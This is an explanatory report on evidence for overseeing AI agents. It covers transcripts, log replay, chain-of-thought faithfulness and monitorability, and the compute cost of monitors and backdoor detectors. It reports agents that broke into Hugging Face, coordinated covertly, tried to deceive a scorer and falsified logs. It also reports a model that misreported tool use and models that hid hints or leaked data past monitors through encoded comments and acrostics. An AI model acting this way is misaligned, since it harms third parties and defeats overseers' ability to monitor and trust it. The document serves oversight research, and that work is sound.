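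The log of an agent's run is usually called a transcript. It contains the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and often its reasoning text. Evaluators who look only at scores may misread them. Suppose two agents each solve 40 of 100 tasks. The first refused the remaining 60, while a faulty tool kept interrupting the second. Both scores understate what the agents can do, and the transcripts show why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes more generally that average pass rates can hide important differences. The institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both refusals and tool faults in a case study of 6,390 transcripts, along with distinctive ways in which models failed.

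### What a log leaves out

Most obviously, even a complete log of past runs does not record what the model would have done with other inputs. How far someone can generalise from a sample of runs is a statistical question.

A log of inputs and outputs omits the model's internal state, so networks with different weights can produce the same log. Recording activations would help, but operators rarely store them for every request.

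An output log can also leave out the effects of tools. An agent's transcript may show that the agent sent a command to delete a file and received the reply "done", but not whether a backup survived or another program needed the file. An investigator has to look for that in the records of the system that ran the command.

Finally, operators don't keep everything. If an operator stores one conversation in 100, chosen at random, a behaviour that occurred in three conversations has a 97% chance of being missing from the log. If the operator keeps only the conversations that users complained about, bad behaviour will look more common than it is. In either case, the analyst needs to know how the records were chosen, because the log alone doesn't show whether an event never happened or went unrecorded.

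### METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine its records at its offices for six days. METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relies mainly on logs.

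The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. METR found that agents with impossible tasks usually led the search for a way to cheat the scorer, the software that grades the results.

The investigators had two main kinds of record. One was a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

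At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check their coverage, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to agents in the set.

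METR could measure how much was missing only because it had a second record of the same events to compare with the 285 transcripts.

The three investigators couldn't read so much text, so they gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. The agents rated the passages they found from 1 to 5, and the investigators checked a selection by hand.

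The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. To test the estimates, METR hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many messages were strings of abbreviations that made little sense alone, but the transcripts often showed who wrote a message, who read it and what the reader did next. METR combined the messages with the transcripts and established that agents assigned each other work, shared stolen credentials and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the rest. It estimates that one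 agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

Evidence like this is easy to miss when a monitor reads one transcript at a time. One reader discussing the report on the online forum LessWrong worried that no single transcript may make it obvious that agents are coordinating.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed an early account from OpenAI that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked. METR's analysis agents examined 100 transcripts from the hour when most agents joined the attack, and could assign several motives to each. They found interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When they had to choose one main motive,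 they chose the scorer for about 60% of the transcripts and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%.

Given the overlap, it is much clearer that both motives were common than that one mattered more. METR describes the two as often ambiguous and did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The evidence also comes largely from the agents' reasoning text, which may not include everything that influenced their actions.

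The transcripts were misleading in one respect without outside information. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. The transcripts recorded this assumption, but METR had to learn from OpenAI that it was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

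### What METR could not establish

On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier message board, which erased the board's contents. METR saw only one transcript from before then. Technical resets also removed parts of many later transcripts, and some seemed to end too early. A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. METR found only small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases.

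Other questions were outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal starting date but confirms that nearly all its evidence came from the July period. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had called on companies before the report to investigate the role of training in serious incidents.

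METR could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A log can show that agents given impossible tasks often cheated, but someone would have to rerun the same agents on solvable tasks to find out whether they would have behaved differently.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts introduced another weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. In one example METR gives, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent was lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Readers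 on LessWrong objected that this method would fail badly if the models were conspiring, and that OpenAI could redact the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

A summary of a log can introduce errors, but because the log is fixed, another reader can return to the same passage and correct them. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, has used AI tools to find cheating in its evaluation transcripts. It has since worked with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on a paper that sets out a multi-step process for reviewing transcripts. The institute has also introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

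### Replaying a log with a new model

An examiner who can run a model can use an old log to produce new evidence. In a replay, the examiner discards the logged outputs and gives the logged inputs to another model. Suppose an update to f changes the weight from −10 to −4. The table shows the original log beside a replay.

| Logged input | Logged output | Output of the updated network |
|---|---|---|
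| (3, 4) | 2 | 17 |
| (1, 7) | −5 | 15 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 35 |

The last column is new dynamic evidence about the updated network. Rereading the log could not have provided it, because the log describes the old version. The users' requests now serve as probe inputs, because they were fixed before the updated network ran. Like any probe inputs, they miss changes that affect only other inputs.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays ChatGPT conversations before it releases a model. OpenAI removes the old model's reply from a recent conversation, has the new model write another, and checks the new reply for bad behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

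Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur, then compared them with what happened. It also made retrospective predictions for earlier models. The median error across all the predictions was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 cases, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

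OpenAI also compared replay with two simpler methods. One used error rates on challenging prompts. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, which amounts to reading the old log as if it described the new model. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change and the new rate substantially better than either method.

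Replay can also reveal behaviour that is absent from the original log. GPT-5.1 Thinking repeatedly used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". OpenAI reports that its replay method would have found this behaviour before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment the company identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

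OpenAI replayed a released model's own conversations with that same model to find out where the errors came from. The inputs and the model were unchanged, so any difference in the rate of bad behaviour had to come from the simulation or chance. The simulation was the largest source of error, ahead of changes in what users asked.

Tools are particularly hard to simulate because the log has no result for a file that the new agent opens but the old agent didn't. Running the real tools could be dangerous, and files and web pages may have changed since. In a test with 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside OpenAI, the company had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It gave that model the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, a database of earlier tool results, and some read-only access to other sources. A judge then tried to tell simulated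 runs from real ones. With this additional information, the rate at which simulated runs fooled the judge rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing.

Replay also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the inputs came from real users. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

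OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Each replay covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. People may also ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one.

Outsiders also can't see a company's private logs, so OpenAI tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a separate post on these experiments, OpenAI reports that WildChat conversations can bring out failures specific to a new model, even though they predate the models tested.

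## What kind of evidence is a chain-of-thought transcript?

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. A transcript of that text is dynamic evidence, like any other log, but the text also affects what the model writes next, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares intermediate tokens to the state that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. Fixing the prompt in advance therefore fixes only the input to the first pass.

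A puzzle from Dhoot and Hao's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) shows both roles. The model starts with 3 and, three times in a row, multiplies by 83, adds 15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If it writes out its work, it produces 70, then 5, then 42. An examiner could stop the model after the first number, change 70 to 71 and let it continue. If the model relies on the written number and makes no mistakes, it will then write 88 and 44. If it had already worked out the answer in its activations, it may still finish with 42.

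An examiner can't distinguish these two cases by rereading the original transcript, and has to run the model again on an edited version. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. How much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task.

### Why long calculations must pass through the text

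*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that for some tasks a model has to put part of its reasoning into the text because of how information moves through a transformer. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the current token and at earlier ones, so information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not from a later layer back to an earlier one. The model can send information back to earlier layers only by writing a token, which leaves the top of the network and enters at the bottom in the next pass.

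If a network has L layers, a chain of steps that each need the previous result can pass through at most L layers before the model writes something. After T written tokens, the chain can pass through up to L·(T + 1) layers. Suppose a model has 50 layers and each step of a puzzle takes 20 layers. The model can do two steps in one pass but not three, unless it has learned a shortcut. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it to finish a three-step puzzle. A 100-step version would need at least 49 written intermediate results.

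Computer scientists have proved more general versions of this argument. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* explains that a transformer with no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Intermediate tokens add little power if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but they add more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also tested the idea on four arithmetic problems. On the three that were inherently serial, transformers could express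 the correct function only with a chain of thought.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show how much a particular model can do without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure that by making the model answer immediately. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on competition mathematics (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Without a chain of thought, Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

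*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a similar estimate from a wider set of tasks, but with wide uncertainty. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where its success rate falls to half. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers put that point at 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks, and would conclude only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes.

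A single figure also leaves out large differences between tasks. Usable benchmark estimates ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for a task that involved monitoring another model's actions. Human time is a poor measure of serial depth because a person may spend half an hour on many small steps that a network can do in parallel.

The same researchers found that extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. The likely reason is that each added token gives the network another position at which to calculate in parallel, and none of that calculation appears in the text.

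### Tests with planted hints

Reasoning text is faithful to the extent that its steps match the ones the model used. Nobody can observe those steps directly, so Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness in 2025 with planted hints. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

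Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The main results cover 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. A language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

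Young also used a second method of classification, which accepted any text that contained certain phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints:

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
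| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a model's reasoning can mention the hint without relying on it. For example, a model might note the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

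DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's test, almost twice its score on the earlier one. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A percentage from such a test therefore depends heavily on the wording of the hints and the choice of judge, as well as on the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

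### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use a simple clue within one forward pass, so the depth argument gives no reason to expect the clue to appear in the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested harder clues. METR chose mathematics questions with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. One of the 131 clues was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately.

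METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with clues of this kind, in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. But this standard is fairly loose. If the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model passes by writing out the calculation, even if it claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

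METR then tested whether a separate model could tell if the solver had used a clue. This model read the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly judged that 96.2% of the other runs had not. It also flagged about 99% of the runs that used clues needing no written reasoning.

These rates are less impressive when the behaviour is rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs involve a clue, a detector with these rates would find nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 380 runs that don't. METR also built its detector to look for this one behaviour, and used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

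Dhoot and Hao tested 11 models with simple and complex hints. With simple hints, models silently chose the hinted answer 3 to 38 percentage points more often than without a hint, with the largest difference for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points. Some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them, so the smaller difference isn't direct evidence that models are more open about difficult reasoning.

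Dhoot and Hao measured which hints a model needs to work out in writing by subtracting its accuracy when it had to answer immediately from its accuracy with a chain of thought. The result depended on the model as well as the task. Most models needed a chain of thought to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. An examiner who relies on the depth argument therefore has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

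Models often wrote out their decoding even when they could have done it silently. The concealment rate stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Monitoring can use this propensity, but training may change it, unlike the limit on depth.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in the reasoning, and had a second model try to predict it from the text. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than the second model could. The answer was in effect settled, but the first model kept writing as if it were not. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. The text changed direction almost only in responses where the probes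 also showed a large change in the predicted answer, so the text did reflect some of what was happening inside the model.

### A partial view or a report that needs checking

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the value of a transcript. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that reasoning text explains how a model reached its answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI, where a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasoning looks sound. On this view, a transcript is a report that needs to be checked against other evidence.

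*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) responds that a transformer's computation is parallel and spread across many units, so any explanation in words has to leave things out. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The paper also warns that developers who treat every omission as unfaithful could end up with models that mention hints without describing what decided the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare chain-of-thought transcripts to the activations of a single layer, which also don't represent the whole computation but which researchers still find useful.

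The two sides disagree less about omissions than about false statements. Suppose a hint points to B and the model chooses B. A transcript that gives two real reasons for B but omits the hint is incomplete, while one that describes ruling out the other options by a calculation the model never used is false. Neither mentions the hint, so a test that checks only for that gives them the same score. Editing the supposed calculation and rerunning the model could help distinguish them, because the edit should change the answer only if the model relies on that calculation.

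Someone looking for misbehaviour often doesn't need to settle the dispute. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate even if it leaves out half of the model's reasoning. Innocent-looking text is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, and Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that it can create a false sense of safety when a model could do harmful reasoning in its activations.

Even when a task requires a model to reason in writing, the model may not need to write down the incriminating part. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a critical essay on the model's safety tests, compares the transcript to a notebook that a revolutionary knows the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use it to note train times and the price of eggs, while keeping the plot out of it.

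### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is a practical alternative to faithfulness. It refers to how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a behaviour of interest by reading the text. A common measure is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) credits to Guan and colleagues (2025):

g-mean² = (share of bad cases caught) × (share of good cases cleared).

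A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a better monitor can raise it even if the transcript stays the same.

A monitor's high score also doesn't show that the reasoning helped, since the prompt alone may have revealed the behaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore defines uplift as the performance of a monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus that of a monitor that reads only the prompt. If X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output, uplift is possible only if I(Z; O | X) is above zero, meaning that the reasoning reveals something about the output that the prompt doesn't.

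Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check that requires no planted hints or examples of misbehaviour. A language model grades the transcript for legibility (how easily someone can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains). But the grader can give full marks to a clear and complete argument that the model being graded never used.

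OpenAI uses g-mean² in several kinds of test. Some change the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Others require the monitor to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. OpenAI compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or all of these.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that monitors reading only Astra's reasoning did worse at most text lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer texts. Monitors that read everything also generally did worse, while those that read only actions and answers did better. Monitorability fell mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes wrote nothing or almost nothing before acting. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors,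 the model sometimes succeeded, but not on tasks that required written reasoning.

The length of the reasoning doesn't explain everything. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but even its longer reasoning read like an independent argument for the new answer. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a way around the rules as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing a constraint.

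Some of the improvements are misleading too. In a test where both models secretly leaked financial figures, Astra was easier to catch from its actions because it usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as spelling out information with the first letters of lines. OpenAI concludes that Astra was worse at hiding the leak but no less inclined to try.

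### Summaries and reasoning that nobody can read

A company may show outsiders a summary instead of the original reasoning text. The depth argument doesn't apply to the summary, because the model doesn't use it in later computation. The puzzle may force a model to write 70 and 5, but a summary can reduce this to "I applied the rule three times and got 42". If the model had written 71 instead of 70, a reader of the summary couldn't find the mistake. An examiner also can't test whether the answer depends on the reasoning text by editing a summary and letting the model continue.

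Summaries may also be missing. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries weren't available through the user interface. The institute had intended to use summaries for monitoring in its cyber evaluations, and warns that such gaps could undermine this kind of monitoring if they continue in deployment.

Readers who see only the final answer may miss even more. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, Young searched for relevant keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B alone, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword doesn't prove that the model acknowledged the hint's influence, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

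The original text can also be hard to read. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases, though some of these would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. The depth argument shows only that information passes through the tokens, and a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human writing.

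Changes to the architecture can weaken the depth argument. Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through some layers more than once before writing a token. If the 50-layer model from the puzzle ran 30 of its layers twice, it would do 80 layers of computation per token, enough for four steps instead of two. OpenAI staff attribute Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability, not to looping. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that the model loops only a little, but argues that the decline is too large for capability alone to explain. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies adopting looping and taking it further.

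Models that reason in a continuous latent space feed a list of activations back into the network instead of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a list of thousands of numbers can carry far more, and the model never has to translate it into words. A record of those numbers would still be dynamic evidence, but an examiner would need access to the model's internals to obtain it. The examiner would then have to interpret it with tools such as linear probes, which can test for a known pattern but can't read out an unfamiliar plan.

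## What does each signal cost to obtain?

The signals differ most in what makes their cost grow. An examiner runs weight analysis and fixed probe inputs once for each version of a model, however many people use it. Live monitoring costs more as use increases, because a monitor has to process every new request. The cost of searching logs and transcripts grows with the amount of stored text and the number of questions asked about it.

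### A worked estimate

Suppose a company runs a language model that has 70 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and processes 10 billion tokens a day. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. This leaves out some of the work of attention, which matters more in long texts.

Running this model on 1,000 probe inputs of 500 tokens each takes 7 × 10^16 operations, or about 12 minutes on hardware that performs 10^14 operations a second. Computing the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices takes only about as many operations as processing a single token, because squaring each weight and adding up the results also takes two operations per weight.

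The company could monitor live traffic by running all of it through a second model with 7 billion weights. This would add about a tenth to the computation needed to run the main model for users. A linear probe on one layer with 8,192 activations needs only about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a ten-millionth of the computation the main model does.

| Signal | Operations | When the company pays |
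|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms of all weight matrices | 1.4 × 10^11 | Once per version |
| Activations on 1,000 fixed probe inputs | 7 × 10^16 | Once per version |
| Linear probe on all traffic | 1.6 × 10^14 | Every day |
| Second model that reads all traffic | 1.4 × 10^20 | Every day |

The second model uses more total compute than the fixed probe inputs after 5 million tokens of traffic, which this company handles in under a minute. The linear probe would take more than a year to reach that point.

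But the linear probe needs this little compute only while the main model is answering, because the activations it uses already exist then. If the company wants to apply a new probe to conversations from a month ago, it has to run the main model on them again, which takes about ten million times as much compute as the probe. Storing the activations would avoid this, but at two bytes per activation, a single layer would fill about 164 terabytes a day, compared with about 40 gigabytes for the text.

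### Weight analysis and trigger inversion in practice

Measured times for weight analysis vary widely. The TrojAI team that used weight statistics needed 613 seconds for the malware detectors in round 12 and 123,545 seconds, more than 34 hours, for the object detectors in round 13. If these totals cover each round's test models, the analysis took about 5 seconds per model in round 12 and 11 minutes per model in round 13.

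Larger models explain only part of the difference. The language models of round 15 had files about twice as large as those of the object detectors, yet the team processed them all in 2,974 seconds. Reese and colleagues attribute the long run in round 13 to the number of features and to the calculation of singular values for many tensors. The work for a norm grows with the square of a matrix's width, but the work for singular values grows with the cube. Doubling the width therefore makes a norm four times as expensive and a set of singular values eight times. (A formal proof about what the weights do can cost far more than either.)

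Early versions of trigger inversion were very slow. In round 10, each team had ten minutes to examine an object detector, but Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took 50 hours on average. A backdoor might turn any class of object into any other, so a scanner had to search 380 pairs for 20 classes, and the trigger could appear in several places in each image.

A TrojAI team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced the scanning time to a few hundred seconds with a scanner called ODSCAN. It selects the pairs of classes most likely to be involved, then searches many positions for a few steps and continues only with the most promising ones. ODSCAN was about as fast as the weight analysis in round 13, although it ran in a different round on different models. A static method is therefore not always faster than a dynamic one.

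Language models are slower to search. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several detection and inversion methods on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. The methods took between 8 and 1,400 minutes per model on one A100 graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, searching the 70-billion-weight model would take between 16 hours and 113 days on the same processor.

One of these methods first tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. It keeps the N best and then tries to extend them, one token at a time. If the first scan takes time T, a search for triggers of up to J tokens takes time proportional to

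T·(1 + N·(2 + 3 + … + J)).

With N set to 10, a two-token trigger requires 21 scans and a three-token trigger requires 51. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) also reports 21 scans per model for a two-token trigger. The backdoors in that paper make a model's answers longer, so the examiner spends most of the time generating answers to measure their length.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the examiner needs 1,000 tokens of text to test each vocabulary token. Then 21 scans take about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 4,000 times as many as the fixed probe inputs require. Both sets of computations are done once, before deployment, so calling them both "static" because of their timing would hide this difference.

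### The overhead of live monitoring

Companies have published compute figures for monitors they use on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The researchers calculate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a Gemma model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

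The first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computation, according to Anthropic. A later classifier that read each answer together with the request was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all the traffic and passes suspicious conversations to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per token, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost is

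c₁ + p·c₂.

In the first version of the cascade, the screening model used about a third as much compute as the larger model and passed on about 10% of the traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it for screening. Anthropic then replaced the screening model with a linear probe, which brought c₁ close to zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, almost eight times lower. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of roughly eight times.

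Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. The same monitor would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. Monitoring also inconveniences users when it blocks harmless requests. The first generation refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, while the new system refused 0.05%.

Google DeepMind found similar savings when detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of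 error were wide.

A cascade saves money because most conversations never reach the better classifier, but this means that classifier can't catch what the screen misses in them. Some monitoring takes more compute. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about processor design, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra's outside users for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI acknowledges this takes significant compute. Monitoring for misalignment is probably harder to do with little compute, because an agent's misbehaviour may become apparent only over many steps, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind were looking for particular kinds of harmful request.

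### The cost of reading logs

A deployment log takes little extra compute to create, because the model has already done the work for its users. An evaluation log takes as much compute as the runs it records. Someone still has to read either kind of log. If METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face averaged 2 million tokens, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 3.6 × 10^20 operations to read them once. Twelve full readings, one for each of METR's searches, would take as much compute as the company in the estimate uses for three days of inference for all its users.

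A good initial search can greatly reduce the number of transcripts a model has to read. An investigator who wants to know only whether an agent contacted outside computers can first search for network commands, then have a model read just the transcripts that contain them. This is another cascade, and the investigator will miss anything the search terms don't cover.

### Preparing a detector

Run times don't include the work of building the detector. For their weight classifier, Huster and colleagues used TrojAI rounds that provided about 23 to 119 labelled models per architecture. Over the whole programme, the evaluators released 19,264 models and had another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to use. Anyone building such a collection may therefore have to train many more models than the detector uses.

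Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, because training also requires calculating gradients. Fine-tuning 50 copies of the 70-billion-weight model on a million tokens each would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, as many as 300 runs of the fixed probe inputs. For a site that checks 10,000 fine-tuned versions of the same base model, that is little computation per version. But training just one copy from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take as many operations as running the model for the company's users for eight years.

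Khilar's method needs only a few clean fine-tuned models, and the examiner can reuse the results from the trusted base model for every later suspect model.

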